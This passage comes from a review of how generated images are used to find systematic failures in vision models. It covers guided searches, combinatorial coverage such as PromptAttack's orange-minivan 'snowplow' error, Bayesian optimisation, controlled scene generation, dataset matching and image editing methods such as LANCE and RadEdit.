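| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The selected photographs were even harder than ImageNet-D, so selection alone could account for a drop of this size. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude instead that failures shared by several models carry over to new models about as well for generated images as for photographs. LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, two models that answer questions about pictures, each had to choose between the correct label and the wrong label that CLIP favoured most. Guessing would score 50%, and LLaVa did no better than that on ImageNet-D.

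ImageNet-D identifies pictures that several models get wrong, but it doesn't directly establish a systematic failure, because that would require error rates that include the easy pictures. The discarded pictures, which the four models had labelled correctly, were useful for training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier further on about 111,000 of them, and its accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of household objects, rose from 21.5% to 26.1%. Training on the same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it to 24.8%.

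### Using the classifier to steer the generator

Both projects generate images without using the classifier and then look for errors, which is wasteful when errors are rare. Another approach is to adjust the generator's inputs until the classifier fails. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) argue in *DiG-IN* that fixed prompts miss any problem outside the chosen list, and that finding the right prompt can be as hard as finding the failure.

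Their method compares two classifiers, f and g. It looks for an image x that f assigns to class y with high confidence and g does not, by maximising

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x).

Augustin and colleagues change the inputs to Stable Diffusion, which are the random noise it starts from and the vectors that represent the prompt, because changing the pixels directly would give the nearly invisible changes of an ordinary adversarial example. They use a version of the generator in which the same inputs always give the same picture, so they can calculate how a small change to each input would affect the two confidences and adjust the inputs step by step. The search begins at the prompt "a photograph of" the class, but it can reach pictures that nobody has described in words, provided the generator can produce them.

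The clearest results came from comparing CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The search showed that CLIP can choose a class when a picture matches only part of the class name. It labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It also labelled a picture with the words "space bar" in front of outer space as "space bar", the key on a keyboard. Augustin and colleagues found similar pictures in LAION-5B, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them.

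The stone bridges are the strongest case, because ImageNet has a correct class for them, "viaduct". CLIP labels seven of the 50 viaduct photographs in the ImageNet validation set (14%) "steel arch bridge". When Augustin and colleagues edited misclassified viaducts until CLIP labelled them correctly, the shape of the arch changed, so CLIP probably relies on that shape. They give no error rate for most of their other findings. The search returns an extreme example, and a person still has to work out what it has in common with other pictures and measure how often the classifier fails on such pictures.

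The method also needs access to the classifier's internal calculations and has to trace every change through the whole generation process. Nudging the image at each step, while it is still noisy, takes less computation. This often goes wrong, according to *NatADiff* (2025), because most classifiers have never seen noisy images, so the direction in which they push the generator is unreliable. The researchers improved that direction by applying image transformations, which weaken the part of the push that only creates invisible pixel changes. This still didn't lead to natural-looking failures, because the push produces an unrealistic image if the starting point is too far from any such failure. They therefore added a second form of guidance.

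A picture can also stay realistic but stop showing the right object. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, point out that a search for difficult images pushes the generator towards rare cases, where it is most likely to lose the intended class. Their method, RiskyDiff, gives the generator both the class name and a CLIP image vector typical of the class. A small network, trained on the classifier's past errors, selects vectors that are likely to cause trouble. At each step, the program estimates what the finished picture x̂ will look like and nudges the process towards a higher value of

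loss(f(x̂), y) + λ · sim(x̂, name of y).

The first term is large when the classifier f fails to recognise class y. The second term is large when the image matches the class name according to CLIP, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

Yu and colleagues used RiskyDiff to generate 20 images for each ImageNet class. A ResNet-50 misclassified 71.5% of them, compared with 65.1% for AdvDiffuser and 12.5% for AdvDiff, two earlier guided methods. RiskyDiff had the highest error rate in all 16 tests across four datasets, but its lead over AdvDiffuser ranged from 0.4 to about 26 percentage points. A generator can reach a high error rate by drawing the wrong object, so these results mean little unless the images show the right class. Using CLIP to enforce this is risky because the CLIP model that Augustin and colleagues tested accepted a waffle as a "waffle iron", and a similar model might make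 the same mistake here.

These error rates also mean something different from those of Wiles and colleagues. If the generator draws flies on flowers without guidance and the classifier gets 4% of them wrong, that 4% estimates how often the classifier fails on such images, at least for this generator. The error rate from a guided search measures how often the search succeeded in causing an error. The two approaches could work well together, with a guided search used to suggest a condition and unguided images used to estimate the error rate in it.

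### Searching with altered pictures and questions

By 2026, several projects had turned to vision-language models, where the search space is much larger because a tester can vary the question as well as the picture. Duan and colleagues convert an existing picture into a grid of cells, each with a number from a fixed vocabulary of visual elements. Their program replaces one number wherever it occurs and converts the grid back into a picture, which changes that element throughout the scene. The method needs no list of conditions, but someone still has to describe the change in words, because the number alone doesn't explain the failure.

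*FuzzingRL* (2026) applies fuzzing, a software testing method in which one program feeds many altered inputs to another to make it fail. It uses reinforcement learning to improve a question generator over several rounds, and the tested model's accuracy falls with each round. The drop could mean that the generator has found many weaknesses or that it keeps exploiting the same one.

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* addresses this problem through the reward used in training. The questioner receives one of 1,000 ordinary photographs and writes several questions about it. It earns a reward only when a question is valid and the tested model answers it wrongly. The reward is larger if the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same photograph, and if it opens with words the questioner has seldom used. The questioner loses points for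 invalid questions. The researchers then sort the questions by the skills needed to answer them, such as counting or judging a viewpoint. They count 126 skills for the trained questioner and 109 for the next best, which was the same questioner before training. These totals measure skills rather than separate failures, and they show that training increased variety modestly.

The results depend on another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether each answer was wrong. Human judges agreed with it on 75% of the 1,200 answers they checked, so some of the reported failures are probably correct answers.

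## Covering a test domain specified in advance

After an open search, a tester knows which failures turned up but not which conditions went untested. That isn't enough for someone who has to vouch for a driver-assistance system. Safety engineers therefore first list the conditions in which a system must work, called its operational design domain, and then test across the whole list. Metzen and colleagues, who work mainly at Bosch, apply this idea to image classifiers. In their view, a classifier for a safety-critical job must not fail badly and avoidably on any subgroup in the test domain, however rare.

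Testing rare conditions as thoroughly as common ones is useful because conditions that are rare in training can be common in use, as snow would be for a car developed in California and sold in Norway. A tester who samples conditions by how often they occur will also generate mostly common scenes, even though a text-to-image model can draw rare ones just as easily.

### From a list of attributes to a ranking

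Metzen and colleagues propose a method called PromptAttack. An expert chooses several dimensions, such as colour and weather, lists the values each can take, and writes a prompt template with a gap for each dimension. For minivans, the template is "{viewpoint} view of {size} {color} minivan in front of {weather} {background}". Filling every gap defines one subgroup, although most dimensions also have a neutral value that leaves the attribute unspecified.

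Stable Diffusion then generates 16 images from each filled-in prompt. If f(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y for image x, the score of subgroup z is

R(z) = median of 1 − f(y | xᵢ) over the 16 images.

The program ranks the subgroups by this score, and those at the top are the candidate systematic failures. To look for one particular wrong label, such as "snowplow", it ranks them by the probability of that label instead. The program can reuse the same images for every wrong label and every classifier, so testing a second classifier takes very little extra computation.

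Metzen and colleagues use the median because some images will be *out-of-class*, meaning they don't show the object named in the prompt. If three of the 16 images contain no minivan, they can raise the average loss by almost 0.19 but will usually change the median very little. However, the median can also hide real failures. If a classifier failed completely on five of the 16 images and was certain of the right answer on the other 11, its median loss would be zero, so the ranking would miss a failure rate of 31%. Metzen and colleagues also acknowledge that the median gives no protection when most of the images are out-of-class.

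### Covering every pair with fewer prompts

One small test domain in the PromptAttack paper has cars in five colours, against five backgrounds and of four types, which makes 100 combinations. Metzen and colleagues could test all of these, but for larger domains they use *combinatorial testing*, a technique from software engineering that tests a subset chosen to give a definite guarantee. In its simplest form, pairwise testing, every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. For the cars, 25 prompts are enough:

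| | Forest | Desert | City | Mountain | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | van | SUV | sedan | cabriolet | van |
| **White** | SUV | sedan | cabriolet | SUV | van |
| **Red** | sedan | cabriolet | sedan | van | SUV |
| **Green** | cabriolet | cabriolet | van | SUV | sedan |
| **Blue** | van | van | SUV | sedan | cabriolet |

Each colour appears with each background once, and all four types appear in every row and every column. Covering all 25 pairs of colour and background takes at least 25 prompts, because each prompt covers only one pair.

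*TestifAI* (2026), which applies related ideas to deep-learning systems, states the assumption behind this reduction in tests: most failures come from interactions among only a few factors. If a classifier fails on all white vans, the test with a white van on a beach will reveal the failure. But the 25 prompts cover only a quarter of the possible triples, so a classifier that fails only on green vans in forests will pass every test, because the only test with a green car in a forest shows a cabriolet. A failed test also doesn't identify its cause. If the classifier fails on the red sedan in the forest, the cause could be a single attribute, any of the three pairs, or the full combination.

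A tester worried about triples can require three-way coverage, in which every combination of three values appears somewhere, but this takes more prompts. The guarantee also depends on how she divides the conditions into attributes, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. If weather and background are separate attributes, pairwise testing guarantees a snowy forest and an orange minivan, but not an orange minivan in a snowy forest. If she merges weather and background into a single attribute called "scene", pairwise testing guarantees every colour in a snowy forest. Two test suites can therefore both have complete pairwise coverage but differ a good deal in the failures they would catch. For this kind of reason, *M³-Test* judges a suite by the failures it exposes rather than by its coverage of inputs alone.

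### The orange minivan

In their main experiment, Metzen and colleagues looked for minivans that ImageNet classifiers mistook for other vehicles, leaving out the most similar classes. Their test domain had four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, which combine into 18,720 subgroups. With 16 images each, the full domain would have taken about 300,000 images. Three-way coverage cut this to 1,230 subgroups and fewer than 20,000 images. This is close to the minimum, since the combinations of colour, weather and background alone require 1,170 subgroups.

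They tested five classifiers. For each, the table gives the subgroup with the highest median probability for "snowplow".

| Classifier | Worst subgroup for "snowplow" | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.32 |
| ViT-L/32 | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.29 |
| ViT-B/16 | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | centre view, large, black, snowy street | 0.19 |
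| ConvNeXt-B | front view, huge, purple, snowy field | 0.13 |

Sixteen images are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, so Metzen and colleagues tested the leading subgroups on larger samples. Of 400 images generated to show a small orange minivan from behind in a snowy forest, VGG16 classified 25% as snowplows. ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, did so for only 1% of the same images, so a quarter of them can't actually have shown snowplows.

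Metzen and colleagues found a failure that testing one change at a time would have missed. They started from a plain rear view of a minivan and separately changed the van's size, its colour, the weather or the background. ViT-B/16 consistently labelled these images "minivan". When they made all the changes together, it labelled 300 of 1,000 images "snowplow". A statistical breakdown of the scores also showed that it took at least three attributes in combination to account for most of the variation in the "snowplow" probability. The researchers suggest that this happens because snowplows are more often orange than minivans are and more often stand in front of snowy forests, while a rear view hides the plough on the front.

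The search also benefited from some luck, because three-way coverage guarantees an orange minivan in a snowy forest but not that the minivan will be small or seen from behind. The 1,230 subgroups were 6.6% of the domain, so a failure that needed one exact combination of all five attributes would have had roughly a one in 15 chance of being included.

The generated images may also not match their prompts. Metzen and colleagues note that many of the supposed rear views among the VGG16 errors were side views, which weakens the idea that the plough was merely out of sight. Prompts with "people" in the background often produced none, and "lightning" usually produced a well-lit scene rather than a storm. But the snowplow error wasn't purely a product of the generator, because the classifiers also made it on some photos of real minivans that Metzen and colleagues found on the web.

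In a second experiment, they looked for a degrading error like the one Google Photos made in 2015, when it labelled two Black people "gorillas". They tested two models trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection. The test domain combined age, gender, region, hair and background into 12,150 subgroups, of which they covered 1,371. One model scored "ape" above "homo", the class for humans, on 25% of the images generated from a prompt for an old African man with long hair. For the other model, eight of the ten worst subgroups described Arab women.

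These figures don't show how often either model would label such people as apes, because Metzen and colleagues compared only two class scores. Some of the thousands of others may have been higher than both. They also say that the generated men looked much alike and did not fully represent the group in the prompt, so the failure probably concerns a narrower set of images. The results still justify a test on real portraits with every class included.

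### Planting an error to see whether the method finds it

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on failures they had planted through the training data. Metzen and colleagues object that planting failures this way takes a lot of computing and doesn't always produce the intended weakness. They instead plant the error in a trained classifier, which requires no further training.

They begin with CLIP as a classifier that chooses between "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck". To make it fail on red vans in forests, they add three further texts: "an image of a red car", "an image of a car with forest background" and "an image of a van". For each picture, the program measures the similarity to all three and keeps the lowest, which is high only if the picture fits every text. It then converts the scores for car, truck and planted error into shares that add up to 1, and answers "truck" whenever

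p(truck) + p(planted) > p(car).

A red van in a forest gets a large planted share and is labeled "truck". A red sedan in a forest fits the third text badly, so its planted share is smaller and it is more likely to keep the label "car".

Metzen and colleagues planted 20 such errors, one at a time, in the domain of 100 car subgroups and recorded how high PromptAttack ranked the right subgroup. Using 16 or more images per subgroup gave close to the best results. The version of the generator mattered much more. Stable Diffusion 1.5 greatly outperformed two newer releases from the version 2 series, which tended to let the car's colour leak into the background or cover only part of the car. Image quality mattered less, since five denoising steps worked well despite producing visibly worse images. Raising the weight of the word "car" in the prompt by half also helped, probably because the generator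 then drew a car more reliably. When choosing a generator for such tests, how well it follows the prompt therefore matters more than how new it is or how good its pictures look.

The benchmark is a favourable test in one respect, because every planted error is exactly one of the 100 subgroups on the list. A good result therefore shows that the ranking works when the list already contains the failure.

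### Letting early results choose the next test

Combinatorial testing sets all its prompts before the classifier labels any images, so the remaining prompts stay the same even if the first 50 results suggest that night scenes are the problem. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues, 2024) instead uses each result to pick the next subgroup.

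*Bayesian optimisation* is a search method for cases where each trial takes a lot of time or computation. A statistical model that is quick to run predicts the outcomes of untried options, and the program tests the most promising one and updates the model with the result. Le Coz and colleagues start with ten random subgroups. They then fit a lasso, a linear model that gives each attribute value its own effect on accuracy and sets weak effects to zero. Next, they test the subgroup with the most potential to be worse than any found so far, refit the model and repeat.

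They tried this on a classifier that detects whether a picture contains a dog, which scored above 99% on ImageNet's validation photographs. Their test domain combined weather, place, time of day, colour and viewpoint, and had 1,032 subgroups after they removed contradictions such as sunshine at night. To compare search methods fairly, they first tested every subgroup on 50 images. They kept an image only if CLIP matched it to its own prompt better than to any other prompt in the domain, and sometimes had to generate hundreds to get 50. This took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, or 12 minutes per subgroup.

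Le Coz and colleagues could then use these saved answers to replay each search. Bayesian optimisation found all 103 subgroups in the worst tenth after testing about 300 subgroups, according to one passage of their paper, or about 40% of the domain, according to another. That is 60 to 80 hours of computing instead of 200. A genetic algorithm, which builds new combinations from the worst ones found so far, did somewhat less well but clearly better than random choice. Combinatorial testing was "not much better than random".

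That last result is less damning than it sounds, because a covering set spreads its tests evenly instead of putting the worst cases first. It should therefore look much like a random sample on this measure. In the same comparison, Le Coz and colleagues describe a set of 61 subgroups as three-way coverage, which seems to be a mistake. Eight colours, seven places and three viewpoints make 168 triples, and each subgroup covers only one of them. Sixty-one is about right for pairwise coverage, which needs at least 56.

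The savings also may not carry over to the minivan, because this kind of lasso adds up the separate effects of the attributes. That works if night lowers accuracy by some amount and a rear view lowers it further, which seems to have been roughly true of the dogs. But ViT-B/16 coped with each of the minivan's attributes separately, so an additive model would predict no trouble for the combination, and the search might test it last. Le Coz and colleagues concede that a subgroup that is difficult for its own reasons may be missed unless the search runs to the end. Pairwise or three-way testing would at least cover every small combination, and a tester could run it first and then let the optimiser choose what to test next.

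### Poses that a prompt can't specify

Object detectors find each object in a scene and mark its position. Their failures can depend on an object's exact angle or size, which text prompts don't control reliably. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for a blue sports car rotated by 50 degrees on a grey background. The angles were inconsistent and generally wrong, the cars were cropped, and the generator sometimes mixed up the car's colour with the background's.

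SCROD divides the work among several models. One cuts a car out of a real photograph. A second redraws it in the chosen colour, guided by the original outlines. A third, Zero-1-to-3, predicts how the car would look from another angle. The program then sets the car's size and position, and a fourth model paints the surroundings, including shadows and reflections. The whole process takes about 50 seconds per picture.

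Boreiko and colleagues found failures specific to one detector in images with plain backgrounds. Faster R-CNN always labelled small sports cars as "airplane" when they were shown at one angle on a grey background, while YOLOv5x6, the largest model they tested, made no errors on these images. They argue that the pictures must show cars if other detectors recognise them, and that low average error rates confirm that detectors can handle such images. The first argument is sound, but the second is only partly true, because YOLOv5x6 had an average error rate of 7% while the small YOLOv5n had one of 59%.

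A detector called FCOS labelled a purple coupe "suitcase" in all 16 pictures of it on painted backgrounds. Turning the car ten degrees corrected all 16 labels. FCOS also took a purple SUV on a foggy beach for a bus in all 16 pictures, and enlarging the SUV corrected 13 of them. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that testing needs this level of control, and a list with only "front", "side" and "rear" would skip most such angles. But the 16 pictures in each set share one drawing of the car and differ only in the background, so a flaw in that drawing could cause all 16 errors. A failure that disappears after a ten-degree turn may also matter little for a detector in a moving car, which sees the same vehicle from a series of angles.

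SCROD handles only one car at a time. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) places two cars on an overhead map of the road and converts the map into a driver's view, so that one car can partly hide the other. The study used 1,200 scenes, with nine generated pictures of each. Each scene's score is 1 minus the detector's median confidence that it had found a car in the right place.

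| Detector | Average precision on COCO, a standard photograph collection (higher is better) | Missing confidence on two-car scenes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2 |

The order is exactly reversed. Boreiko and colleagues take this as a warning against choosing a detector by its average score. The warning is fair, but some of the reversal may come from the choice of measure. Average precision depends on how a detector ranks its findings, while missing confidence also depends on how high its confidence values generally are. A detector that finds every car but reports each with 70% confidence would do badly on missing confidence.

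### Driving tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent work applies test domains to real photographs as well as generated images. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) starts from a list of attributes and uses CLIP to label the pedestrians in driving photographs. CLIP makes mistakes, so the researchers checked 60 images per attribute in each dataset by hand to estimate how reliable its labels were. Like any search of real photographs, this method misses combinations of attributes that nobody has photographed.

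*Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that fills gaps in a test set with generated images. The program uses a vision-language model to label each test image as day or night. It then checks whether the model under test represents day and night images differently, because if it doesn't, the difference probably won't affect the results. If night is important but scarce, the program converts daytime images into night ones. On driving scenes and camera-trap pictures, the enlarged test sets better distinguished models trained on night images from models that weren't.

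Hashemi and colleagues found that prompts written by hand performed very poorly for this purpose. They had to train the converter on real day and night pictures, so it works only for conditions that someone has already photographed, though those photographs need not be in the test set. PromptAttack needs no such photographs, but its images may be less faithful. According to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), generators sometimes ignore details such as the colour of clothing and produce more fantastical images as prompts become more unusual. Covering a domain evenly produces many unusual prompts. In the dog experiment, images of green dogs in the mountains on a rainy night were mostly cartoons, though images of the same dogs in snow were not.

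### How common the conditions are, and who wrote the list

Some safety engineers reject testing all conditions equally. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a classifier will always make some mistakes, so testing should estimate how often it will make them in service. Combinatorial testing cannot estimate this, because it ignores how often each condition occurs. He imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of 94%, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. With the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about three to four, the accuracy is 90.7%.

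He is right about overall accuracy, and the average of PromptAttack's scores should not be reported as a failure rate. But his argument is not a reason to avoid even coverage when looking for failures. Both testers could have found that the classifier is worse on dogs, and either could have calculated the 90.7% by weighting the two results. Weighting 18,720 subgroups is harder, because nobody has counts for subgroups such as orange minivans in snowy forests. Wiesbrock has experts state how common each attribute is and describe the main dependencies, such as colder weather in winter, and a program computes the rest. He demonstrates this on automatic trains. The weights would hold only for one place and use, so a classifier moved from California to Norway would need new ones.

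A more basic objection is that the list contains only what its author thought of. PromptAttack tested minivans in 13 colours but never with a roof box, a trailer or a broken headlight, so even complete coverage of its list would leave these untested. No one would have thought to include "red dot" in a test domain for envelopes, but Wiles and colleagues found that failure by searching freely. Some features are also hard to list because a prompt can't easily describe them, and Metzen and colleagues give a particular spatial layout as an example. The domain narrows further if the generator cannot draw some groups of people.

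One partial answer is to make the entries less specific. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) put plain cubes of different sizes in front of a simulated car and record whether it crashes or stops safely. This covers the size of an object nobody thought to list, such as a mattress, but not a colour or texture that makes an object hard to see.

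Another approach is to revise the list of conditions as results come in. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) tested a pedestrian detector in a simulator by varying one group of conditions at a time. The detector systematically missed children and got worse in fog, and both conditions were on the list. But it also failed on an adult at short distance, which none of the listed conditions explained. Background clutter was the suspected cause, so the paper added visual contrast with the surroundings to its description of the domain.

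## Changing one thing at a time with matched or edited images

When the pedestrian detector in *From Failure to Alignment* missed an adult standing close by, background clutter was only a possible cause. To confirm it, a tester would need pictures of the same scene that differ only in the clutter. Some researchers hold every reported failure to this standard. They would blame the beach for a high error rate on cows "on a beach" only if nothing else in the images changed. The cause matters for repair because an engineer who gets it wrong will collect the wrong photographs for retraining, and the model will keep failing.

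A *counterfactual image* is meant to differ from a reference image or dataset in one stated respect. A *confounding shift* is an unintended change that accompanies the intended one and may be the real cause of an error. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how badly a confounding shift can mislead a tester.

### A plate in the grass

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly labelled only 2% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". The effect of the grass was much smaller when the generated plates matched ImageNet's own photographs more closely.

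| Pictures of plates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, "in the grass" | 2% |
| Matched to ImageNet | 90% |
| Matched to ImageNet, in the grass | 75% |
| Matched to ImageNet, empty | 6% |

The main cause was missing food. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's were almost all empty, even when the prompt was just "a photo of a plate". To check this further, Vendrow and colleagues photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass. They show the classifier's label for each photograph but give no error rate, so the photographs illustrate the effect of missing food but don't measure it.

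The grass also raised the error rate, from 10% to 25%, which is enough to count as a systematic failure. The Stable Diffusion pictures had also exposed a real and severe failure, but it occurred on empty plates, so the description of it was wrong.

The problem can be written as a sum. For pictures of one class, let z be the condition under test and u everything else in the picture. The measured rise in the error rate is

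Σᵤ P(error | z, u) · P(u | z) − Σᵤ P(error | u) · P(u).

The error rate can be higher on images with a condition z because the condition itself makes errors more likely, or because those images have a different mix of other features u. Matching is meant to make P(u | z) equal to P(u), so that any remaining difference in the error rate is due to the condition.

Wiles and colleagues avoid part of the problem by generating their baseline pictures with the same model. Stable Diffusion's plain plates were empty too, so comparing them with its plates on grass would probably have shown little difference. This protects against a flaw that all the generated pictures share, but not against one that appears only under the tested condition, as when only the beach cows are small. It can also hide real failures. If a classifier already gets nearly every plain plate wrong, grass can't add many errors, so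 the comparison wouldn't show the rise from 10% to 25%.

### Matching the generator to the dataset

Photographing the same kinds of plates in new places gives the most control, but it is slow and may be impossible for subjects such as polar bears. Search engines are faster, but Bing also returned almost only empty plates for "a photo of a plate with utensils". Vendrow and colleagues therefore adapt the generator to the dataset.

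They use a technique called Textual Inversion, which adds a made-up word to the generator's vocabulary. A text-to-image model represents each word of a prompt as a vector. For each ImageNet class c, they add a new token S_c and look for the vector v_c that best stands for ImageNet's training photographs of that class. They add noise to those photographs, leave the generator itself unchanged, and adjust only v_c until the generator removes the noise as accurately as possible. In the usual notation for diffusion models, they minimise

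E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, "a photo of a S_c")‖²

over v_c, where ε is the added noise, xₜ is the noisy picture at step t, and ε_θ is the generator's estimate of the noise.

After 3,000 steps, the token stands for much of what the photographs have in common, including details missing from the class name, such as the food on the plates. A tester can then use it like any other word, as in "a photo of a S_plate in the grass". Vendrow and colleagues released tokens for all 1,000 classes under the name ImageNet*.

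Some of the generated pictures still lack the object or the condition. To remove them, the researchers compare each picture with two captions in CLIP's joint embedding space, one naming only the class and one only the condition, and drop the picture if either similarity is too low. This filter is subject to the same errors as CLIP. For the object, they set the threshold so that 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs of the class would pass. For the condition, they chose the lowest threshold at which every picture they inspected was correct.

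The share of generated pictures that passes the CLIP threshold depends heavily on the condition. It was 92.6% with no condition, 80.3% for "in the grass", 62.9% for the beach, 48.3% for rain, 41.0% for orange objects and 29.9% for pictures that also include a person. The 92.6% is suspiciously high, because the threshold rejects one in five real photographs but only about one in 14 pictures generated with no condition. At least by CLIP's measure, these pictures are more typical of their class than the photographs they should match. They probably leave out some of the odd angles and half-hidden objects that make real photographs hard.

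To check the pictures, Vendrow and colleagues paid crowdworkers to look at grids of 48 images and select those that showed a given object or condition. Five workers saw each grid. The images came from ImageNet*, from Bing, and from a CLIP search of LAION-5B, the collection that AdaVision also uses, with ImageNet photographs as a control. The conditions were night, blue, beach, snow and sketch. Workers found both the object and the condition more often in ImageNet* pictures than in Bing's. The LAION-5B images showed the condition almost as often as the ImageNet* pictures, but showed the object less often. Filtering the ImageNet* pictures improved both rates. The study shows that the pictures contain what they should, but Vendrow and colleagues did not ask the workers whether anything else had changed, so it does not test the main claim for matching, which is that nothing else does.

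### Twenty-three shifts

With a token for every class, a tester can apply one condition to all of ImageNet. Vendrow and colleagues applied 23 conditions this way, covering backgrounds, weather, lighting, colours, accompanying objects and artistic styles, and tested a wide range of classifiers. They report two numbers for each condition. The *absolute impact* is the average drop in accuracy from plain generated pictures to pictures with the condition. The *ID/OOD slope* (for in-distribution and out-of-distribution) is the slope of a straight line fitted across classifiers, relating accuracy under the condition to accuracy on the plain pictures. A slope of 1 would mean that each point of accuracy gained on plain pictures comes with a one-point gain under the condition.

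Impact and slope can differ a good deal. For example, "in the water" and "studio lighting" have a similar impact, but the slope is higher for water. A team could expect a generally better classifier to help with objects in water, while studio lighting may need separate attention. Lighting changes generally had lower slopes than background changes, and colour changes fell in between.

The benchmark leaves out some of the hardest cases because it includes a class under a condition only if at least five pictures pass the filter. It also treats each condition as either present or absent. *CNS-Bench* (2025) varies the strength of each condition, for example by adding more and more snow. On its snow and cartoon pictures, accuracy fell by an average of 7 percentage points for an ordinary vision transformer and 10.6 points for a classifier built from a diffusion model. The gap between them widened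 as the changes grew stronger. Errors that increase steadily with the amount of snow are harder to attribute to a chance flaw in one batch of pictures.

### Editing one photograph at a time

Matching makes a set of generated plates resemble a set of photographed ones, but it doesn't produce pairs of images that are identical except for the grass. Editing produces such pairs. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts from a labeled photograph and changes one element of it.

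A captioning model describes the photograph in at least 20 words. A language model then rewrites the caption, changing only its subject, an object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture (for example, from a photo to a painting). Prabhu and colleagues trained the language model on about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5. A filter discards rewrites that would change the class.

Editing the photograph to fit the new caption is harder, because changing one word of a prompt can give a completely different picture. The program first has to find inputs from which Stable Diffusion will redraw the original photograph. It runs the generator backwards from the photograph to noise and records the points z_k that it passes through. Running forwards again should retrace this path, but it tends to drift because of *guidance*. At each step, the generator estimates the noise once with the caption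 and once with an empty text, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture fits the caption better. *Null-text inversion* corrects the drift by adjusting the vector ∅_k for the empty text at each step, so as to minimise

‖z_{k−1} − S(ẑ_k, ∅_k, c)‖².

Here c is the caption, ẑ_k is the current point, and S takes one denoising step from it. Once these steps reproduce the photograph, the program substitutes the new caption. It also reuses the original attention maps, which link words to regions of the picture, so that whatever the unchanged words describe stays in place. Finally, it uses CLIP to test whether the picture changed in the same direction as the caption.

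Prabhu and colleagues applied the method to 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context, such as "dog sled" and "howler monkey". They produced 781 edited images from 750 photographs. They also had the generator redraw the photographs without any edit, to test whether redrawing alone causes errors.

| Classifier | Original | Redrawn, no edit | Edited | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
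| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 5.8 |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% | 4.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% | 8.0 |

Redrawing had almost no effect, so the errors must come from the edits. But some edits removed the object. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% no longer showed the class, they alone could lower accuracy by about four points for ConvNeXt, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, which is all of ConvNeXt's drop and about two thirds of the drop for the other two. The averages may also mislead because some classes, such as "swimming cap", had many more edited images than others, and edited swimming caps were particularly hard for the classifiers. Comparing each edited image only with its own original would remove this second problem.

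The raters gave the images 4.2 out of 5 for realism, 4.5 for making only relevant changes, and 3.7 for success in carrying out the edit. Background changes affected the classifiers' confidence most, but they also scored lowest for success, at 3.3, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture. Other edits also introduced confounding changes. Changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" in a picture of a miniskirt also changed her clothes, and changing "typewriter" to "stapler" removed the space bar, which the classifier was supposed to recognise.

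The method is more useful for suggesting causes than for measuring an average drop in performance. Changing the breed of the dogs in a picture lowered a ResNet-50's confidence in "dog sled", even when the new breed was another popular sled dog. Changing photographs to paintings lowered the model's accuracy in 14 of the 15 classes. Prabhu and colleagues warn that a failure on a single picture needs testing on more images from the class before anyone calls it systematic.

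### Removing the disease but keeping the drain

Such pairs would be useful in medicine. A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) should fail on patients whose lung has recovered but who still have the drain. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) found only 16 such X-rays in their test set. They tried to make more with LANCE, but editing out the collapsed lung could also remove the drain. The generator had learned from X-rays in which the two usually appear together, so it had picked up the same correlation that the test was supposed to expose.

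RadEdit uses two masks. An *edit mask* marks the region that must change, such as a collapsed lung, and the prompt affects only this region. A *keep mask* marks the region that must not change, such as a drain, and the program restores it after every denoising step. The generator can slightly adjust the rest of the picture to avoid a visible seam around the edit.

Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to test two kinds of classifier. The pneumothorax classifier trained on X-rays in which drains nearly always accompany the disease. The COVID-19 classifier trained on infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another, so it could tell them apart by the markings that hospitals put on their X-rays. RadEdit removed the signs of disease and left the drains or markings in place. For each task, they also trained a comparison classifier that had less opportunity to rely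 on the drains or markings.

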